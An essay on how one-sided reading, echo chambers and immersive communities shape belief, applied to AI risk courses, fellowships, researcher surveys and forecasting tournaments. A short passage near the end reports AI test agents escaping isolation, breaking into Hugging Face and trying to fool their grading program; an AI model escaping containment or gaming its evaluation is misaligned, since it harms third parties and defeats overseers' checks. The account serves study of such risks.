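Nora does not want to mislead herself. But the philosopher Derek Parfit thought people could deliberately look for evidence in a way that favours a belief they want. He suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. This resembles Davis's advice to would-be believers, and it seems to let Sally steer her beliefs while responding reasonably to everything she reads.

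Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this is impossible if she keeps in mind what she is doing. He compares it to sitting on a jury. When the prosecution finishes, the facts may look bad for the defendant, but a sensible juror doesn't yet conclude that he is guilty. She knew that the prosecution would present only incriminating facts, and it could probably have found some even if he were innocent. Her opinion should depend on whether the case is stronger or weaker than she would expect from one-sided advocacy.

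Salow thinks the same is true of books. Someone who picks up a creationist book expects it to contain facts that evolutionary theory has trouble explaining, so her present confidence in evolution should already take such facts into account. Reading the book should make her less confident if its examples are stronger than she expected and more confident if they are weaker, so she can't expect in advance that it will lower her confidence.

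Salow also imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He could ask a well-informed friend to tell him he is popular if he is, and to say nothing otherwise. The plan fails because he would know that silence meant he was unpopular.

This argument is about the evidence a person gets, and Salow accepts that people can manipulate their beliefs in other ways. Someone could print the case for a claim on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans, and find the first more convincing. Or she could ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, and forget having asked. One-sided reading may work too, because people often fail to allow for how someone selected what they read, but it would then work through a mistake, as the second course does with Nora. If Sally reads only believers, she can expect to become more confident only if she expects to forget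 or underestimate what she left out.

Salow supports his view with a stranger scheme. Some philosophers hold that seeing a red wall in good light gives a person conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall under a red lamp gives her no evidence either way. If they are right, Salow could ask his friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular and to shine a red lamp on it if he isn't. Looking at the wall would then either prove that he is popular or give him no evidence either way. Salow finds this absurd, and concludes that people must always be able to tell from their evidence what their evidence is. He admits that this conclusion is radical, and that some readers will decide instead that biased inquiry is possible.

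A believer may think of religious experience in a similar way, saying that really hearing God removes all doubt, while imagining his voice proves nothing either way. If that were right, Sally could take up prayer knowing that any voice she heard would either prove God's existence or leave her confidence unchanged. By Salow's reasoning, she can't have such a guarantee. If she can't tell the two experiences apart, she should treat hearing a voice as evidence only to the extent that it is more likely if God exists than if he doesn't.

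### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

A person can read both sides and still persuade herself, because she decides how closely to examine each argument. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* discusses a well-known 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. When people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies, each side tended to become more confident that it was right.

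People might simply be dismissing evidence against their view. Kelly uses a puzzle of Saul Kripke's to show how they might justify this. If I believe that the death penalty deters murder, I must think that any evidence against this is misleading, so I might as well ignore it. Kelly objects that my opinion would then depend on which evidence I happened to meet first. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, for example, I would end up agreeing with whichever one I consulted first.

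The people in these experiments examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and many of the flaws they find are real. Kelly gives the example of Cebes, who hears Socrates argue that human beings have immortal souls and is sure that they don't. If Cebes rejects the argument just because he rejects its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him go through it line by line until he finds that a word has changed its meaning, he has a good reason to reject it, and that reason would be just as good if someone who believed in immortal souls had found the flaw.

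The same thing happens with explanations. Suppose that a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A supporter takes this as a sign that the penalty works. An opponent looks for another explanation and may find one, such as the neighbour's larger cities. If she does, she is right to give the fact less weight, because how strongly a fact supports a theory depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows about.

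Each step can therefore be reasonable while the overall result is lopsided. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, and four on each side have serious flaws. Someone who checks only the studies whose conclusions she dislikes will rightly throw out four of them and count ten against six, although the sound studies are split evenly. Her error is to treat the ten she didn't check as if they had passed the same inspection. She could correct it by checking them, or by assuming that about as many would have failed.

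Kelly says that how long to spend on an argument is a practical question, which may depend on whether one has a plane to catch. How confident to be afterwards depends on the evidence. Sally therefore doesn't have to check everything, but her confidence should allow for what she did not check. In a parish, she may get plenty of help finding the weak points in an atheist's argument and very little help finding those in the sermon.

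### Learning whom to distrust

The company a person keeps also affects which objections she hears and how seriously she takes them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can go wrong. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear some relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics, so that he hears about the latest opera but not about his country's slide into fascism. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders regularly, but they have learned to distrust them.

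Bubbles make people overconfident because agreement seems to confirm what they think. Nguyen says that someone who picks her friends because they like the Paleo diet should give little weight to the fact that they all recommend it. The same applies to the campaign group running Nora's course. Its members may all agree that there is solvent in the wells, but people who doubted it had no reason to join, so Nora should not give the word of twenty members twenty times the weight of one member's.

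A bubble is fairly easy to burst, because members who hear the missing arguments have no special reason to dismiss them. In an echo chamber, the same arguments can strengthen members' beliefs. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group and will make them call it a cult. When outsiders call it a cult, his followers see that his prediction has come true and trust him more.

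The followers are making the same mistake as Nora. Outsiders would call the group a cult whether or not there were ghosts, so the accusation is no evidence of ghosts. It would be evidence only if it were more likely with ghosts than without, and then a friendly reception would have to count against the leader. Members who treat every outside reaction as confirmation fail the average-credence test.

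Distrusting most outsiders is sometimes justified, however. Nguyen points out that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the Nazis' rise would have been right to think that most people around her were corrupt and hostile to the truth. A group is an echo chamber when its members discredit people just for being outsiders, regardless of how reliable they are. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) takes a harder line, holding that all bubbles and echo chambers are intrinsically problematic and that anyone in one should try to escape.

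Nguyen thinks someone raised in an echo chamber may be blameless, because a child has to trust her parents, and a teenager who investigates outsiders carefully will still judge them by what her parents taught her. He is less forgiving of adults who give up most of their many sources of information for the comfort of belonging. Sally would be joining as an adult, but she wouldn't deserve that criticism just for going to mass. She might deserve it if she stopped listening to her brother.

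### Practical signs

How far Nora should trust her reaction to the course depends on how often it convinces people when the wells are clean. She won't find that in the brochure, but she can look for signs of it.

She can begin by asking what she and the organizers are trying to do. Either answer will satisfy her if she wants to know *whether* there is solvent in the wells, but if she wants to become convinced *that* there is, she has a motive to examine the evidence for it less strictly. If the organizers measure their success by how many people they convince, they have a reason to get better at convincing people even in towns with clean wells. But choosing an answer in advance is only a warning sign, as Nick's case shows.

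Nora can ask what the course would have been like if the claim were false. She might discover that the group runs the same course, with the same slides, in a town where tests later found no solvent. If it convinced as many people there, her own reaction is weak evidence for the claim. She can also ask what happened to people who left unconvinced. A good course should leave some people unconvinced, and the organizers should be able to explain what those people thought without blaming it all on laziness or bad character. In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Falbo proposes that inquiring into a question is impermissible if one can rationally be sure that it won't improve one's understanding of the question. If Nora knew that her reaction would be the same whatever was in the water, and that she would learn nothing else about it, the course would fail even this modest requirement.

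Who chooses the evidence also matters. A trial can use one-sided advocates because each side has one and the jury knows which side each is on. A reading list that looks neutral but comes entirely from one side is more dangerous than an openly partisan one, because readers won't know to discount it. Adding a session on objections helps less if the organizers choose the objections. Nora would do better to ask a well-informed critic what to read.

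It also matters when a person stops looking. Salow notes that someone could investigate until her credence first passes 0.9 and then stop. This isn't biased if she updates correctly. If she starts at 0.2, her chance of ever reaching 0.9 is no more than 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22 percent, and the cases in which she never reaches it balance those in which she does.

Nora goes wrong if she forgets the courses that didn't convince her. Suppose three courses like the first leave her unconvinced, her friends suggest another each time, and the fourth convinces her. If the four results are independent given the actual condition of the wells, her credence should now be about 0.015. Someone who remembers only the fourth course will put it at 0.4. Even if the wells were clean, she would have about a 76 percent chance of finding at least one of four courses convincing. She can protect herself by deciding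 in advance how many courses to take, or by counting every one she took.

Finally, she can ask what she would lose by leaving. If she would lose her friends, her job or her home, she has a strong motive to find the group's arguments good enough, and other members have the same motive not to admit their doubts to her. Such losses don't show that the group is wrong, since people who leave a hospital or a university also lose friends and income. But they make her continued agreement, and everyone else's, weaker evidence that the group is right.

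Friends outside the group make it easier to leave. Nguyen describes Derek Black, whose father was a neo-Nazi and who became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At college almost everyone shunned him, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Shabbat dinners. As Black came to trust Stevenson, he began to see how badly his upbringing had misled him. He left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world.

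### Where the test is hard to apply

The average-credence test is exact only if a person knows the relevant probabilities, and usually she doesn't. Nora might guess that the course convinces anywhere from 10 to 70 percent of people in towns with clean wells. If the figure is 10 percent, being convinced should raise her credence from 0.2 to about 0.67. If it is 70 percent, her credence should rise only to about 0.22. An honest guess can therefore leave her unsure how much the course should change her mind.

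The test also assumes, as Salow does in his formal argument, that she has already thought of every possibility and can see what each piece of evidence supports. But people often learn without new evidence, by noticing a flaw in an argument or thinking of a new explanation. Nobody can assign a probability to an idea she hasn't had yet, so the test gives no clear result for a course that mainly teaches new ideas.

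Ambiguous evidence causes further difficulty. MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?* describes the philosopher Kevin Dorst's argument that reasonable people can become polarized in predictable ways, because they look for flaws in different places. If he is right, a person might foresee which way her opinion will move without being irrational. The test would then be better at raising suspicion than at proving that she has reasoned badly. But if she can foresee the direction, she can also ask someone to look for flaws where she would not.

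Salow sets aside the hardest case, a practice that changes a person's epistemic standards. The test compares Sally's credence now with the credence she expects to have later, and assumes that she will weigh evidence the same way both times. If a year in the parish changes how she weighs it, her confidence could rise predictably even though she applied her standards correctly throughout. But by her original standards, she could not attribute the whole rise to what she had learned about God. To see how much of it came from evidence, she could describe what she had learned to someone who shared her old standards and ask how much it changed his confidence.

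## What AI risk courses, fellowships and communities do to participants' beliefs

Nora could judge her course by asking how many people it convinces in towns with clean wells. We can't run the same test on a course about *AI risk*, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, because there is no second world in which AI has turned out to be safe. A newcomer can still look at what these programmes involve, who joins them, and how people responded when researchers showed them arguments they had not sought out.

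### What a newcomer goes through

The London nonprofit BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and recommends starting with a general one. Its *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours, over five days or five weeks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In each of the five units, participants read and write for three hours, then spend two hours on a video call with about eight others and an AI safety expert who leads the discussion.

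BlueDot tells applicants that it cares about what they will do next, not about their CVs. It aims the course at people who have read some essays and doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well. It promises that they will leave with an opinion on which threats matter, concrete next steps, and contacts who can "open doors". They also get a certificate and can apply for grants. The course page quotes four prominent people on how powerful or dangerous AI could become, but nobody who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

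In September 2026, BlueDot Impact listed the five units as the race to AGI, the drivers of AI progress, pathways to harm, strategies, and starting to contribute. The harms include loss of control over AI, authoritarianism and the misuse of biology. The fourth unit has a session near the end called "Examining the objections", after which participants write their own assessment of the situation. The April outline had no such heading, although it set aside two and three-quarter hours for choosing a focus, studying it and making a plan.

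Session headings are only a rough guide to content, since a session on loss of control could include a sceptic's essay, but the order of the sessions matters. A participant on the five-week schedule reaches the session on objections in her fourth week, after a unit on harms and most of another on what to do about them. Even if the objections persuade her, her task the following week is to plan how she will contribute.

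Student groups run shorter programmes. OAISI's *Strategy Fellowship*, a reading group at Oxford in autumn 2024, lasted six weeks and asked for two hours a week. It covered when advanced AI might arrive, how AI systems improve with scale, and which institutions and technical methods might make them safer. It was intended partly for people already working on AI safety. Other organizers use BlueDot's material. One *Course Intake Form* invites people to study *AGI Strategy* together in person, meeting for two hours a week over five weeks and preparing for three hours before each meeting. Some newcomers arrive less directly, through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. Its free introductory course lasts eight weeks, and many of the people they meet in the movement will consider AI risk one of the world's most important problems.

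A research fellowship is closer to a job. MATS began a ten-week programme on 28 September 2026, with mentors from AI companies and research groups. Fellows work on AI security, governance and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The next programme, in early 2027, will last 12 weeks, pay $6,400 a month and cover housing, meals, travel and computing costs. Fellows also get a research manager, who according to MATS may help with career advice and job applications. *Where do MATS alumni go?* puts a typical cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Each research stream chose its own fellows until summer 2026, when MATS began reviewing applications centrally.

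Someone who leaves a reading group after two weeks loses very little, but by the end of a fellowship, a participant's income, housing, references and most of her recent friendships may depend on the field.

### Careers are not beliefs

BlueDot Impact reports more than 10,000 alumni and lists the AI companies, government bodies and charities where some of them work. It once said on its home page that a quarter of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that fellows in a recent programme rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average.

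These figures describe careers and satisfaction, and provide little evidence about whether participants changed their minds. A person who applies to spend three months on AI safety research probably already thinks it is worth doing. The fellowship may have given her skills and contacts without making her any more worried. Alumni surveys need careful interpretation even as evidence about careers. *Where do MATS alumni go?* uses answers from 123 people, and warns that they chose to respond, that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented, and that their opinions of how much MATS helped them are subjective.

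If a survey found that alumni worry about AI far more than the general public, there would be four possible explanations, all of which could be true at once. The alumni might have learned something on the course, or they might have been just as worried when they applied. The sceptics might have dropped out before the survey, or the alumni might have adopted the view of the people around them.

### Interviewing researchers who had not asked

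*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports on conversations Vael Gates held in February and March 2022 about the future of AI and its risks. Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. They had agreed to be interviewed but, unlike people who apply to BlueDot, had not set out to study AI risk. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, and fewer than half had heard of AI alignment.

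Gates asked them about two standard arguments. The first is that it may be very hard to give a powerful AI system the goals people want it to have. The second is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve that goal once it is off.

Five to six months later, the researchers received an email with two yes-or-no questions. In reply, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, so sceptics dropping out can hardly explain the result. Each researcher had talked to one interviewer, so there was no group whose opinions they could absorb.

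Learning is therefore a more plausible explanation here than it would be for course alumni. Weak evidence that people new to the subject were more likely to report a lasting effect slightly supports this explanation, since we would expect that pattern if an argument matters most the first time someone hears it. But the question was "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", and *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* records only a yes or a no, so a researcher who became convinced that the worries were confused could truthfully have said yes. Some may also have said yes out of politeness to the interviewer. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many AI researchers would have reported a change of mind over the same months without an interview.

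In the same analysis, researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more likely to sympathize with the arguments. Earlier exposure may have persuaded them, or people inclined to agree may have been more likely to read about the subject and remember it.

### A random reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a comparison group. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with research or work experience in machine learning. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each respondent was then given one of four short readings, chosen at random by a computer, and rated the statements again.

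In one reading, Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, explains why alignment is difficult. In another, Bill Joy warns about dangerous technologies, mostly ones other than AI. In the third, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a vivid scenario of what AI might do in the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* news story about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction.

Readers were assigned to groups at random, so prior interest and friendship could not explain a difference between the groups, but Field found no clear difference. On average, people were slightly more concerned after the readings, though chance could easily have produced the change, and concern changed about as much after Aschenbrenner's scenario as after the news story. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

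Field thinks firmly held worldviews may have made people resistant. The experiment may also have been too weak to detect an ordinary amount of persuasion. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each reading. A course lasts 25 hours, so the result is little evidence of what a course would do. It does suggest that AI researchers seldom change their minds when they first read a famous essay.

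Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share subgoals such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it fairly well or well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Some other differences look bigger. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

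Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That may be right, since someone who has never heard why a machine might resist being switched off could change her mind on hearing it. But concerned people also have more reason to read the research, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern even if the research persuaded no one. Doubters who looked at a few papers and found them silly would have stopped before learning the vocabulary. And people who join the field may pick up its terms and its worries together. Knowing a subject's terms probably goes with accepting its claims whether those claims are false, as in astrology, or true, as in bacteriology.

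The make-up of the sample increases this doubt. Most of the AI safety researchers in it had taken part in ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded Field's study. Safety researchers were only about a tenth of the respondents, but their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This small group, who know all the terms and worry about AI risk as part of their job, could produce much of the correlation. Field also found that the most concerned people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so general knowledge of AI does not seem to make people worry.

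### Months of argument with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice tested whether long discussion changes people's minds about AI risk. Months of discussion should persuade intelligent sceptics if the arguments for AI risk are strong and people only need time to understand them, and should calm the worried if the arguments are weak.

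A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 people. Some were specialists, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither group changed the other's views much.

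The follow-up concentrated on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, making forecasts and talking online. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by people in effective altruism and at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

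| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap hardly closed. Many participants also said the discussions were not the reason for any changes they made. The fall from 25 to 20 percent might partly be a statistical accident, because people selected for extreme answers tend to give slightly milder ones when asked again.

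Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they differed over what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace human beings as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics tended to distrust such arguments and to assume that the world changes slowly, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger, for instance if independent testers found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

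Such stubbornness is common among experts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked with opponents in this way. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and most of the others said it was complicated.

The collaboration is a poor model of a newcomer's experience, because the Institute chose people who already disagreed strongly. But it took at least as many hours as *AGI Strategy*, and the participants learned the arguments thoroughly. If people often leave courses much more worried than they came, the cause must partly be something the collaboration lacked, which may be participants with open minds at the start or a group in which most people agree. Participants in both groups expected to learn a lot about AI risk from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that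 the influence of peers matters. Following well-informed friends can be sensible, but a group whose members all do so can stay wrong for a long time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. It also finds that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This gives the sceptics a reason to expect faster progress than they did, and perhaps to put slightly less trust in their sense of how slowly the world changes. It does not show that the specialists were right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict how well AI will do in mathematics tests and still be wrong that it will kill everyone.

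### People whom immersion did not settle

A data scientist in Finland who helped run her local effective altruism group spent years trying to decide what she thought about AI risk. She read two of the best-known books on the subject, and the more famous one made her take it less seriously. She also took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an earlier course by the team behind BlueDot. Afterwards she could explain for the first time why a very intelligent machine would not automatically share human values, but she still had no settled opinion on how serious the risk was.

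During the course she noticed that she was playing a part. In discussions she used the field's vocabulary, talked about what "we" should work on, and confidently made comparisons between machines and people that she did not really believe. After each meeting she was relieved that nobody had noticed. Pascal expected acting the part to change the person, but in her case only the opinions she voiced in the part developed. She kept her own doubts out of the discussions, so nobody had the chance to answer them or be convinced by them.

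She had a personal stake in whether the risk was real. If it was, there was important, well-funded work she was already qualified to do, alongside people she admired. If it wasn't, she feared that effective altruism had made an enormous mistake and that she might have to leave it. She eventually asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she decided AI safety was unimportant. They said yes, unless she actively worked against it.

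She also began asking people what they had read before they became convinced. People in her own circle most often answered that they had started reading because they had always thought the subject important. Through the course she found three people who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety, and all three credited the famous book that had put her off. These are only a few conversations, but they suggest that some people hold the belief before they start reading while others get it from an argument, and that the same argument can convince one well-informed reader and put off another.

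Newcomers can also feel pressure to be independent. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalls being told that he needed to form an "inside view", his own understanding of the problem, without relying on people he thought smarter. He took this so seriously that he almost gave up on the field. Although such advice encourages independence, a newcomer who must form her own opinion while hearing mostly one view may well arrive at a version of that view.

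Others look back and blame their own reasoning. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* blames the way people write numbers. People write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten, which can be as large as they like, but they write chances as percentages, and nobody feels comfortable writing a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point. They therefore count all the lives but set the chance of saving them too high, which is a real trap for anyone who multiplies the two. But the piece also suggests that the chance of AI safety work being effective may be below 10⁻⁵⁰. Hardly anyone could justify such confidence about something so uncertain, and a much less extreme figure would make the same point.

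Plenty of people enjoy the courses and find them useful. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, by a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praises the course for covering incentives, coordination and institutional capacity as well as technology, and for moving on to what people can do. Participants who write about their experience, whether satisfied or not, are probably not typical, so their accounts cannot show how common either reaction is. They do show that people can spend months among worried people without becoming worried, and that someone who sounds convinced in a discussion group may not be.

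### Recruiting and teaching

The organizers recruit openly. BlueDot Impact says its mission is to build the workforce for a safe transition to advanced AI, and MATS says it wants to remove a bottleneck in the supply of researchers. They also say they teach people to think. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, an invitation to the 2023 course, offered participants a place to "engage, evaluate and debate these arguments" and a chance to meet others keen to reduce the risks. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, a course of about 40 hours, asks participants to come ready to "defend and revise" their views.

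Medical schools also recruit and teach, which is uncontroversial because their students don't enrol to find out whether diseases exist. Recruitment helps a newcomer who already thinks AI is dangerous and wants to know what she can do about it. For a newcomer who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, recruiting can conflict with teaching. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?*, which describes an older format, says the organizers designed the courses for people who "recognise the potential risks" and want to act. The organizers could fairly say that they never promised a neutral investigation of whether the risks are real.

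Counting the participants who go on to work in AI safety also misses one kind of success. A participant who studies the material closely, concludes that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, and returns to her old job may have learned more than anyone else in her group, but the count leaves her out.

When the data scientist in Finland raised concerns with people who cared about AI safety, she rarely felt that they treated those concerns as information. They seemed to be working out whether she was worth persuading. She suspected that this impression was unfair to most of them, but a newcomer who feels it will learn to keep her doubts from the group.

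Some critics think the problem is the community's motives. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that people in AI safety have an unusual stake in being right, because if they are, they may be among the most important people in history. Superforecasters, by contrast, would lose very little by raising their estimates, the commenter said. On this view, an argument that can't persuade careful people with good records isn't strong enough. Another commenter had suggested that people worried about AI risk need long arguments simply because they are predicting something unprecedented. The first commenter accepted this but replied that positions that are hard to argue for are usually false.

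This is a reasonable warning, but it does not show that courses install beliefs. Superforecasters have a stake too, since their reputation rests partly on expecting things to go on as before, which served them badly on AI progress. Another critic, who takes the risk seriously but distrusts estimates as high as 80 percent, argues that arguments may be selected as well as people, which applies more directly to courses. A community that spends its days looking for ways AI could go wrong will find many and pass on the most striking. If fewer people look for reasons it might go right, even a conscientious organizer who picks the best available essays will end up with a lopsided reading list.

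### A trial that would separate the explanations

A course that runs many groups a year could easily measure how it affects people's beliefs. It would admit applicants as usual, then randomly choose who starts this month and who starts later in the year. Everyone would estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before the draw and again when the first group finished. The answers of those still waiting would show how much opinion had changed without the course. This comparison matters when news could also change people's beliefs, as in 2026, when BlueDot added a session on the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents had broken into another company's systems. If only participants were surveyed, any effect of the news would look like an effect of the course.

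To separate learning from the influence of the group, a third set of people could read the same material alone, with no discussions.

| Explanation | What the trial should find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Concerned people chose to join | Participants are worried at the start, and end up no more worried than the people who waited |
| Sceptics dropped out | Those who finish are more worried than those who waited, but the difference disappears when everyone who got a place is counted |
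| Participants learned something | They know more and forecast AI developments better, and people who read alone change their minds about as much |
| Participants adopted the group's view | They change their minds more than people who read alone, without knowing more or forecasting any better |

The last two rows are harder to tell apart than they look in the table, because people also learn from discussion. A good facilitator may clear up a misunderstanding that someone reading alone would never notice. Organizers could separate the two by randomly assigning some groups to a well-informed sceptic who uses the same readings. If those groups finished much less worried than the others, much of the effect would depend on who led the discussion, as Cohen's view of analytic truth seems to have depended on which university he attended.

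The trial would have to be larger than most of the studies so far. Writing in favour of higher tuition fees moved students' opinions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. A student society would find it hard to recruit that many people, but an organization with 10,000 alumni would not.

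Participants would also need to be able to answer honestly. Someone who hopes for a grant or an introduction, or who fears disappointing her friends, has a reason to sound concerned. An outside researcher should collect the answers and keep them from the organizers. The researcher should ask again a year later and include the people who left, since religious fervour in the Philippines had faded within thirty months, and worry about AI might also fade once the meetings stop.

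## Joining an AI risk community to see for oneself

Until an organizer runs such a trial, a newcomer has to decide whether to join an AI risk group without knowing how often it would convince people if its claims were false. She can still consider what she could learn there but not at home, and how a year of membership might affect her judgment.

### What joining can teach

Secondhand accounts of AI can mislead even people who study it for a living. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) could exploit particular flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had badly wrong before she helped investigate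 the attack. For instance, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers to the test. In fact about 700 agents had worked together, and most were trying to find out how the grading program worked so they could fool it.

If Cotra, a professional, could be so wrong after reading the early accounts, a newcomer who relies on headlines will probably do worse. But Cotra changed her mind by going to OpenAI's offices and studying the agents' own records, and a reading group would not have corrected her. Her example supports studying the evidence closely, and supports joining a group only if the group helps people do that.

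Judging the arguments also takes skill. Nanda, who was a researcher at Anthropic when he wrote his essay, points out that PhD students take several years to form their own view on one narrow subject. He thinks deciding whether AGI could destroy humanity is harder than answering most thesis questions, and he was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research. He advises newcomers to try ten hours of research, write it up and get feedback rather than shut themselves away to think.

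Joining an AI risk community is a good way to learn how AI systems behave. Someone who predicts how a model will respond to a change in its training can run the experiment and see whether she was right, much as a medical student can check a diagnosis against a biopsy. She can't check her estimates of the chance of human extinction this way. A year in the field could therefore make a newcomer a much better judge of some steps in the argument without making her a better judge of its conclusion.

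A person who refuses to look into AI risk has also made a choice. She will still vote and plan a career on some assumption about where AI is heading, and if the danger is real she will miss it. James made the same point about agnostics. This gives her a reason to examine the evidence, but she may be able to do that without joining a community.

### How joining can mislead

The people who choose a newcomer's readings often hope to recruit her and may later help her find a job. She has to trust them before she can assess them. Nanda accepted the general arguments for AI risk as a student, took a course, did three internships in a row and joined Anthropic. He developed clearer views on his own research area later, on the job. He considers this normal, and says that forming a view starts with deferring to others and slowly filling in the reasons. One of his main aims at work was to absorb as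 many of his mentor's concepts as he could.

Apprentices in most fields learn by immersion. Philosophy students at Harvard who came to reject the analytic/synthetic distinction, and those at Oxford who came to accept it, presumably learned this way too. Nanda admits that even his more detailed account of why AGI is frightening takes a lot on trust, including that AGI will arrive.

He also warns of *information cascades*. Suppose Alice thinks a problem matters, and Nanda works on it because Alice thinks so. Bob doubts Alice's judgment, but he sees two people who agree and joins them. Charlie then sees three people who agree. Each newcomer sees more apparent support for the problem's importance than the last, though only Alice has examined it.

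Acting on a view can cause trouble even when a person knows she is only acting on it. Nanda imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. He would give each a credence of 0.1, but he thinks he would get more done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's views. If he only acts on those views, he accepts them without believing them, which is a sensible way to run a research project. Sally started the same way at the parish. But someone who spends two years defending an idea she gave a one-in-ten chance may stop thinking of it as unlikely.

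Leaving also becomes harder. Nanda was greatly relieved to realize that he could explore AI safety for a year or two and still go back to finance. A newcomer can tell herself the same at each step, but after several steps it may no longer be true, because her other skills have lapsed.

### How close this comes to Pascal's advice

Unlike Pascal's unbeliever, who had chosen the belief he wanted before he went to mass, a newcomer to an AI risk group usually hasn't decided what she wants to believe. The organizers, however, may have already decided what they want her to believe.

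Pascal's reader also needed the belief itself, because in the usual Christian view God rewards people for believing, whereas believing in an AI catastrophe does not by itself help prevent one. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and repairs a hole in a test environment does as much good as a colleague who puts it at 90 percent and makes the same repair. If even a small chance of extinction justifies a great deal of work, people have a reason to do the work but not to become more convinced.

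People can still reward others for believing, or need belief themselves to keep going. Nanda gives four reasons for forming a view of one's own and cares most about motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. He is unconvinced that thinking for himself will make his beliefs more accurate, since he could adopt the views of smarter people who have thought for longer. Motivation is a practical reason to form a view, and although Nanda doesn't tell anyone which view to reach, only the view that the work is worth doing will motivate someone who has already taken a job in AI safety.

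Outsiders can examine the evidence about AI risk more easily than Pascal's evidence for Christianity. On Jones's account, the convert needs grace before the evidence fully convinces her, and her brother cannot check whether she has received it. He can, however, read the arguments about AI and much of the evidence for himself.

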